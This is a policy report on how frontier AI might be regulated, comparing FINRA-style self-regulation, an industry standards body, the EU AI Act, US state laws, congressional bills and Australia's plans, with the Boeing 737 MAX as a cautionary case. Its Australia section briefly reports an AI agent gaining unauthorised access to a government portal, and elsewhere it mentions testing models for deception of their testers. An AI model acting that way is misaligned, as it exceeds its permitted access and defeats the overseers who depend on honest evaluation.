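Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026. He wanted Congress to create a supervising agency and require frontier developers to join a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as that SRO. If a model scored above a set level on a biology test, its developer would have to submit results from further tests before release. If the developer released it anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and impose a fine. The Forum can't currently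 make its members do anything, so this would be a huge change.

The idea became more attractive to the industry in June, when the US government restricted several models without having settled rules for doing so. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of export controls. It then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

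That month, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, and linked to Thomas's article. Companies that had developed a frontier model would become members. At first, outside auditors would check each year whether a company had followed its own safety framework, and the company would confirm this to the FARO before each major release. Once common standards existed, the FARO could require audits against them. Walker's announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026), calls the audits "voluntary", which describes only the first stage.

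Google's plan gives companies considerable protection from their auditors. The auditors would see a predefined set of documents, companies could respond to the findings before the report was final, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence. Giving companies a chance to fix problems is reasonable, but auditors limited to predefined documents would find it hard to spot anything the company had left out.

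In July, Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, set out a more ambitious plan. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but published the essay under his own name. His standards body would have two phases:

1. **Voluntary review:** Developers share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. It tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception, with help from federal agencies and national laboratories.
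2. **Compulsory review:** Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.

The body would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model and update its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first. It would initially develop the tests with the companies, then later build its own and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train on them. If the danger became serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

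Thirty days is enough for the bottleneck tests that the Frontier Model Forum describes, which take up to a couple of weeks, but not for an audit of a whole company. "Up to 30 days" also sets no minimum, so in the voluntary phase a developer could hand over a model the day before launch. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough to make compulsory, or by when. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary testing but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules.

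Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised the plan. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei favoured a stronger regulator, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release.

Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal inside the government, for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC (reprinted in Claims Journal, 2026). Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. The report left open which tests the regulator would run, who would fund it, and how the SEC would oversee AI companies. The administration later circulated a draft executive order to create an SRO for frontier developers, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*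 reports that the effort lost momentum.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then went ahead without the government. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* revealed the body's likely name and reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

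The companies at first wanted federal oversight. Stan reports that they gave up on it when the draft order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In the fullest public account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the government's plan. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before it got more involved.

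The Authority would reportedly have four main jobs:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The Authority's founders had not decided how membership would work, whether it would test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government institute that already tests frontier models. Some founders thought CAISI had too few resources to do enough. The Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need testing. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face the first round of tests, but could face later ones once their models were capable enough.

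The working group had discussed several well-known people for senior posts but had not yet approached all of them. They included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as a scientific adviser, METR founder Beth Barnes. METR knows as much about testing frontier models as almost anyone outside the developers. But if Barnes took the post while still running METR, she would be advising a body that might certify her own organisation.

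The Authority was still being planned according to the most recent detailed reports, from late September. If it opens in early 2027, it will be too late to certify the auditors that the signatories of the Joint Commitment promised to hire by 31 December. It could still set standards for those auditors' work or for their replacements.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
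| Membership | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Open to developers of frontier models; voluntary review at first, compulsory later | Undecided |
| Funding | Industry fees | Mostly industry | Not reported |
| Rule approval | The SEC | "Federally overseen", but no approval process described | No government approval |
| Testing power | Can inspect firms and investigate them | Tests models that developers share, then all frontier models for the US market | Undecided |
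| Sanctions | Fines, repayment, suspension and permanent bars | None described at first; later, no US release without a pass | Not announced |
| Appeal | Within FINRA, then to the SEC and federal courts | Not described | Not reported |

In the example above, the Authority most resembles the first case, in which no agency can credibly take over. It would still face some outside pressure from state laws and bad publicity, and a new Congress might act. But none of these would alert the Authority to a particular test that was too easy or make it investigate a particular founder.

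### Could the biggest developers control it?

FINRA has thousands of members, so no single firm has much influence over its budget. Thomas expects an AI regulator to have perhaps a dozen members, each with far more political influence than a typical broker. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to companies paying the agencies that rated their debt, whose ratings lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

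Small numbers also have an advantage. Thomas argues that the public and the supervising agency could watch a few developers closely, whereas Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. His more detailed proposal, Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, includes several defences against capture:

- Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public and 10 industry governors.
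- Members would elect the industry governors together. In April Thomas had wanted a seat for every company, but he now thinks elections would make it harder for one company to push through rules that favour it.
- The supervising agency would decide which companies had to join, so existing members couldn't draw the line to suit themselves.
- The money would come from a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would spread the cost across all their customers and make the regulator less dependent on any one developer.

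His method of choosing independent governors is weaker. A candidate would need majority support from both the sitting independent governors and the industry governors. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but the rule would also let the industry block anyone it considered too strict.

Thomas also expects developers to support enforcement against their rivals. Each rule burdens some companies more than others, so at least one company will usually gain from its enforcement. Developers may support enforcing a rule that burdens only one or two companies, but they are less likely to support enforcing rules that heavily burden all of them, such as a long delay before every release.

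Nguyen and colleagues would separate the regulator's jobs instead of relying on its board. AI companies could fund shared testing tools but not the work of deciding what counts as safe, and public-interest institutions would do the testing. Companies would commit funding and model access together for several years at a time, so they couldn't withdraw either after a bad result. This would probably protect the standards better than adding a few more independent governors, but someone outside the industry would have to pay for writing the standards.

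### Would it shut out open-weight developers?

In September, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs rules but objected to those companies choosing who writes them. As a smaller competitor, Cohere has a commercial interest in the dispute, but economists have long had the same worry about industries that set their own minimum standards.

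Hassabis replies that the rules would cover both open and closed models from any country, but exempt models below the frontier. He would also give open-source developers representation on the board. Thomas adds that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to train, so the cost of compliance wouldn't keep many competitors out.

However, an open-weight developer couldn't obey a rule requiring it to monitor its users, no matter how much money it had. Thomas would put open-weight models under a separate system. The supervising agency, not the SRO, would write the rules for them, and could keep a public list of models that had passed its tests. The public would pay for the first round of testing. A business that used one of these models would have to declare that it hadn't weakened the safeguards or increased the model's dangerous abilities.

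This would spare open-weight developers from rules written by their rivals, although companies that deploy their models would have no part in the SRO. It would also reach most business use but, as Thomas acknowledges, not a determined individual with a downloaded copy. The planned Standards Authority would leave many open-source developers out of the first tests, which would spare them an early burden. But if the founders write the benchmarks without them, these developers could later face rules they had no part in making.

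### Constitutional limits on private power

The US Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give to a private organisation. Courts have generally allowed private bodies to help regulate an industry as long as a public agency keeps the final say. A private AI regulator that could block a model's release would need close supervision, because its decision could cost a company billions of dollars.

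In 2024, a federal appeals court found in a case brought by Alpine Securities that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision on its merits. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to Hoefer. He concludes that an AI regulator would be lawful if a federal agency could reject or rewrite its rules and review serious penalties before they took effect. He also proposes that the law expire after five years unless Congress renews it.

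Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, thinks supervision can't solve the constitutional problem. Under the Appointments Clause, the president appoints, and the Senate confirms, officers who exercise significant federal power, although Congress can let the president alone, a court or a department head appoint less senior ones. Morgan argues that FINRA's officials exercise such power without a proper appointment, so FINRA is unconstitutional. His employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, made the same argument to a court in 2026. This is an advocate's position, and FINRA is still operating, but a court that accepted it could also undo a FINRA for AI.

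Thomas and Morgan disagree most sharply about independence from the president. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so he wants an SRO board that the president can't dismiss. Without one, he expects AI policy to swing with each change of government. Morgan argues that the Constitution forbids anyone from enforcing federal law without answering to the president. A design that met Morgan's objection would lose much of the independence Thomas wants.

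A more practical difficulty, according to the Cato Institute, is that each approval and appeal needed to make an SRO lawful also slows it down, although supporters want one because it can act faster than a government agency. Cato would have the government keep the power to compel disclosure, impose penalties or block a release, or would let a private body's decisions on these matters take effect only after a prompt review. Testing and technical standards need less supervision, so private bodies could continue to update them quickly.

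A voluntary body mostly avoids these constitutional problems because it exercises no government power. For the same reason, the Standards Authority can't require anyone to join, and any serious penalty it imposed could raise antitrust problems. As a temporary solution, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement with antitrust protection. CAISI would approve the resulting standards, and the government could then limit its AI purchases to companies that followed them.

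### Which agency could supervise it?

No existing agency is ready to supervise an AI regulator. The SEC has by far the most experience with self-regulatory organizations, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological threats. A new agency could hire the right people, but might take years to set up.

CAISI has the most relevant expertise, but it isn't a regulator. In April Thomas wanted to leave it alone and create a separate agency. By July he preferred to build the supervisor from the parts of CAISI that test models and coordinate with other agencies, and leave its standards work with its parent body, NIST. That would be risky, because CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months in the job, and Kahn reports that CAISI was thought to have lost influence in disputes within the administration.

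The Cato Institute would have several private bodies, each overseen by an agency that already knows the subject, to avoid relying on one supervisor. For example, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would oversee the body for cyber risks, and the Department of Health and Human Services would oversee the one for biology. CAISI would decide which models counted as frontier models and set a minimum standard for testing. This would use the agencies' existing knowledge, but a general-purpose model would need approval from several bodies, and some dangers, such as a model that deceives its testers, don't clearly belong to any of these agencies. Cato also warns that developers might seek out the most lenient body.

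Any of these bodies would hold valuable secrets. Nguyen and colleagues note that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset. Tests of frontier models would soon produce such information, and a body with early access to every major developer's models would become a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues recommend deciding before the first test which results the public will see, which only the developer will see, and which the government will classify.

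They also doubt that the science is ready for a simple pass-or-fail test. Benchmarks saturate and models change after testing, so they would certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on a given day. A supervisor would need its own experts to judge those procedures. If it had only the SRO's reports, it would struggle to tell whether the industry was safe or the SRO was lenient.

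## What does government oversight add, and what does it still leave to industry?

Unlike a private body, a government can force an AI developer to hand over information, bind it to rules it hasn't agreed to, punish it, and stop it from releasing a model. Laws in the EU and California already grant some of these powers, and bills in the US Congress would go further. Most of these measures still leave developers to write their own safety frameworks and run many of the tests.

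| Power | Law that grants it | Bill that would grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Compel information | EU AI Act: the European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself | FRONTIER Act: licensed assessors could see the largest developers' unredacted records at any time |
| Bind companies that refuse to join | California's SB 53: covers every developer above its thresholds | FRONTIER Act: would do the same across the United States |
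| Impose penalties | EU AI Act: up to 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | FRONTIER Act: up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Stop a release | EU AI Act: the Commission can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal | SAFE AI Act: the Commerce Secretary could block a model |

Governments can also impose obligations on companies that refuse to volunteer, which an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum cannot do. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the AI Act still applies to its models.

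### From the EU's AI Act to its code of practice

The AI Act requires a company whose model poses a "systemic risk", meaning one large enough to affect the EU as a whole, to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

The code of practice and European technical standards can fill in the detail, and a company can use either to show that it complies. The standards mainly concern high-risk uses, so most of the detail for frontier models comes from the code.

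Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the code. The Commission's AI Office organised the process, and about 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others could comment. Developers also had their own workshops with the drafters, and some campaigners thought these gave developers too much influence. But no developer had a vote, so the least careful one couldn't block a requirement, as it could in an industry group that needs unanimity.

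Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Companies have the same duties whether or not they sign the code, but signing changes how they prove compliance. The AI Office mainly checks whether signatories follow the code. Companies that haven't signed must show that their own methods are adequate, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

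The safety chapter's strictest rules cover procedure and deadlines. A signatory must give the AI Office a report on a new model by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report first. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure involving its model, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. But the company still decides how much risk is acceptable and explains its choice to the AI Office. In 2025, Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about three weeks late. That is roughly the longest delay the code allows, and the code would have required Google to send the AI Office an interim report first.

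The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, test a model through its interface or source code, appoint outside experts, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn. The maximum fine for a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion would be €3 billion. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

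A developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval before launching a model, so if the first adequate report arrives on launch day, officials will be judging a model that customers already have.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act relies too much on self-regulation. Developers have wide discretion under the code, and companies help write the technical standards, both of which could weaken the rules. Enforcement is also divided between the AI Office and national authorities. Suppose one company makes a model, a second builds it into an agent that books travel, and a third runs the agent. If the agent misuses customers' data, each company may hold only part of the evidence, and more than one authority may have to act.

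The code is stricter than the Act on some points. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, while the code requires extensive precautions against it. Some of the most useful detail is therefore in the code, which companies sign voluntarily.

The EU has also postponed some of its deadlines. In June 2026 its member states gave final approval to the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. The duties for general-purpose models were not delayed.

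### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires any developer that trains a model above the state's computing threshold to publish a report when it releases the model. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. The law leaves the risk thresholds to each company and doesn't require an outside audit.

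Suppose one company promises 200 hours of expert testing for each new model and does 150, while another promises 20 hours and does 20. California can fine the first company for breaking its promise, even though that company tested its model far more thoroughly than the second, which complied.

The law still makes a company's framework enforceable. If a company skips a test it promised, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it changes its framework significantly, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers.

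A developer could therefore lawfully drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it published and explained the change. Companies also have a reason to write vague promises, since a promise of "appropriate testing" is harder to breach than a promise of 200 hours of testing. The law's effect will depend partly on how strictly California interprets such phrases. Ziosi and colleagues expect the state's choices to affect AI rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

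The fines are small for companies of this size. In the earlier example, a developer could save $11 million by skipping a test. A $1 million fine wouldn't change its decision even if the state caught every violation, though the prospect of a public lawsuit might.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is also setting up an AI office within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

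The first version that New York's legislature passed, in June 2025, would have gone further by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's approach, in which the state holds companies to limits they set themselves.

Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer can probably use much the same framework in all three states. State laws may therefore produce a common format faster than the Frontier Model Forum has, but they won't hold developers to the same level of safety.

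### Federal testing without a federal law

The federal government tests frontier models mostly under agreements with their developers. On 5 May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced that it would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024.

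A group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) does the work under CAISI's direction. It draws staff from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. This gives it access to specialists and secrets that private evaluators lack. But *US to evaluate upcoming models* notes that the group hadn't disclosed which benchmarks it would use, so outsiders couldn't judge the tests.

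President Trump added a second process on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. Under the order, a small group of security agencies develops classified tests of models' hacking ability. If a model scores above a classified threshold, the government asks its developer for access up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to a first group of "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers take part voluntarily.

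The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake, which is much the same criticism that developers face for evaluating their own models. The Federation proposes that research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the work. These centres don't depend on AI developers for income, because the government already funds them and their contracts restrict outside work. Their staff could also see classified material, though the extra check would take time.

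The order said it did not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this and other steps created a licensing system in practice. If so, the system had no published criteria, so developers couldn't know in advance what they had to do to pass.

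Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the controls on Mythos and Fable and in the delay and later approval of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders competed to influence the outcome for the Anthropic models. The government had the power to stop a release, but CAISI, the office with the most relevant expertise, was not making those decisions.

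Federal officials announced incident-reporting rules in October 2026. Congress could make a reporting requirement harder for a later administration to withdraw by putting it in a statute, as two of the bills below would.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan later revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

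*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ on how much of the work the government would do itself.

| | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
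| Who sets the standard? | The government | The new regulator | Mostly the companies, with no binding federal safety standards |
| Who can block a model? | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by refusing approval before release | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |

FRONTIER is closest to the state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes the July version, which divides developers into tiers by computing, revenue and AI spending. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework that met minimum requirements, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed organisation to assess them continuously.

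That organisation would check whether the company had kept its promises and whether it had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. A company could then not pass an audit just because its own rules were weak. But the assessor would need estimates of both the risk and the benefits, and developers have no agreed way to estimate even the risk.

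If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model, including its use inside the company, with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and could last another 90 days before renewal. The company could demand a hearing and go to court. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

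Under the July text, this would have been the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would have protected developers from sudden, unexplained restrictions like those of June 2026, but it would also have prevented the government from acting quickly on weaker evidence.

MONITOR would require approval before every release of an advanced model. A developer would have to show that its model was safe enough, whereas under FRONTIER the government would have to justify stopping it. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic said its own often were, because a licensing system would keep the model off the market. But a slow or badly run regulator could delay useful models along with dangerous ones.

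SAFE AI goes furthest. Government staff would test models before companies use them internally and again before release. The earlier test would cover the period when outsiders usually know nothing about a model. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give them a financial reason to protect people who aren't their customers.

The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a company increases its models' abilities and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

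According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), SAFE AI would set minimum requirements that states could exceed. The other two bills would also leave stronger state laws in place. This was a big change from July, when FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting for frontier AI.

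Campaign groups had asked for much of this. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations called for government-set safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and no weakening of state laws. FRONTIER does not meet the demand for government-set standards. One signatory, FAR.AI, tests models and could gain work from compulsory audits, but most of the others, such as Consumer Reports, could not.

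None of the bills is close to becoming law, and only SAFE AI has a Republican sponsor. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again. An earlier bill, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, also hasn't passed. It would make developers submit models to the Department of Energy for testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that it set a minimum fine of $1 million a day for refusing to take part or for releasing a model in breach of its ban.

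### Australia's plans

Australia decided to legislate after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare statistics in June 2026. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced six duties for developers of the most advanced models, as Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, describes. They would have to:

- keep security controls in place while they develop and run their models
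- identify and manage serious risks
- submit their models to independent evaluation
- tell the government quickly about significant incidents
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- update their practices as standards change

A new regulator would enforce the duties. The government expects to introduce the legislation in early 2027, but when it announced the plan, it had not published a bill, set the penalties or defined exactly which developers the law would cover. It had also raised the idea of a criminal offence for AI companies that fail to prevent harm.

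Most of the six duties resemble promises that frontier developers have already made elsewhere. The main additions are compulsory evaluation and a regulator that can impose penalties. Australia may have trouble enforcing those penalties against a company with few staff or assets there, unless it is willing to restrict access to the company's models. It can learn from evaluations done in larger countries if their governments share the results.

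### Can governments do the job?

Self-governance fails when the people checking a model lack skill, time, independence or information. Government oversight can fail for the same reasons.

**Staff and expertise.** The June draft of a broader AI bill, from which FRONTIER developed, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. IFP, a think tank, has called for at least $84 million a year. Either sum is less than a tenth of the $1.3 billion that FINRA spends on policing brokers. Even if Congress authorised the money, it would have to approve the actual spending separately.

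CAISI's legal position is weak too. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted in June to write the centre into law, but until Congress passes such a bill, an administration can reorganise or close it. The July version of FRONTIER gave most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce, who would have had 180 days to write three sets of rules. The criticism in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* is serious, because an official without a staff can make little use of even well-written powers.

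A joint industry body could adopt a testing rule within weeks if its members agreed, whereas legislation can take years to come into force. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models more than five years later. In the meantime, companies began using AI agents widely, and Gardhouse and colleagues say the Act was not designed for them. SAFE AI would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months, or in July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

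Governments can also act very quickly, as the United States did with its export controls in June, but it did so without settled rules. If governments wrote rules in advance and kept an emergency power for cases the rules miss, they would not have to choose between speed and predictability.

A regulator can be independent of AI companies and still answer to politicians whom those companies lobby. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been giving to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might have made it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

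Companies are entitled to suggest laws, and lawmakers need their technical advice, but the public could judge this suggestion only because someone leaked it. Lobbying over a regulator's individual decisions is harder to see than lobbying over a bill, and the contest for influence over Mythos and Fable happened almost entirely in private. Written findings, published reasons and court review would make such pressure easier to detect, and FRONTIER includes all three in some form.

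Every law described here depends heavily on what developers report. California officials learn about the risks of internal models from summaries the companies write, and the EU's AI Office starts from a developer's own model report. Incident-reporting rules work only if the company notices an incident, recognises that it qualifies, and reports it. The power to demand records helps, but officials have to know which records to ask for.

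### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has the kind of regulator that many people want for AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can demand information, fine a manufacturer, refuse to certify an aircraft and ground a fleet. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Both crashes involved a system called MCAS, which automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On each flight that sensor gave false readings, so MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

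The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Under a long-standing legal arrangement, about 1,500 Boeing employees could act on the agency's behalf, for instance by approving designs and test results. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. Boeing paid these employees and controlled their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

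Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS seem minor. It had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 could fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and would have owed Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they needed it. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed didn't know about the change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those staff.

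The FAA also failed to act decisively when it had better information. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nothing changed. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, later than China and the EU, and kept it grounded for 20 months. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's control over delegated staff and made it illegal to put undue pressure on them.

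The FAA had practical reasons to delegate. The manufacturer's engineers know an aircraft better than anyone else, and American airlines had become extremely safe under this system. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. An AI regulator with a budget of $100 million would face the same temptation to let companies check themselves. It would also have much less experience to draw on, and frontier AI has no equivalent of the FAA's detailed design rules and decades of accident records.

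The three bills differ in how much they would delegate. Under SAFE AI, government employees would do the testing. They don't depend on a developer for their pay or promotion, but the government would need to recruit them in a field where companies pay far more. MONITOR and FRONTIER would use outside organisations, which are further removed from the developer than Boeing's employees were from Boeing. But under the July version of FRONTIER, each developer would hire its own assessor, much as factories in Gujarat hired their pollution auditors before the experiment there. The government would license the assessors, and Congress's own auditors would report every year on whether the assessors were still independent of the industry.

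A regulator needs enough skilled people to repeat some of the tests, whoever ran them, and to notice when a model has changed since it was last tested. The FAA's training specialists approved a version of MCAS that Boeing had already replaced with a more powerful one. AI developers change their models and safeguards far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft, so requiring them to report every significant change, and checking that they do, may matter as much as testing before release.
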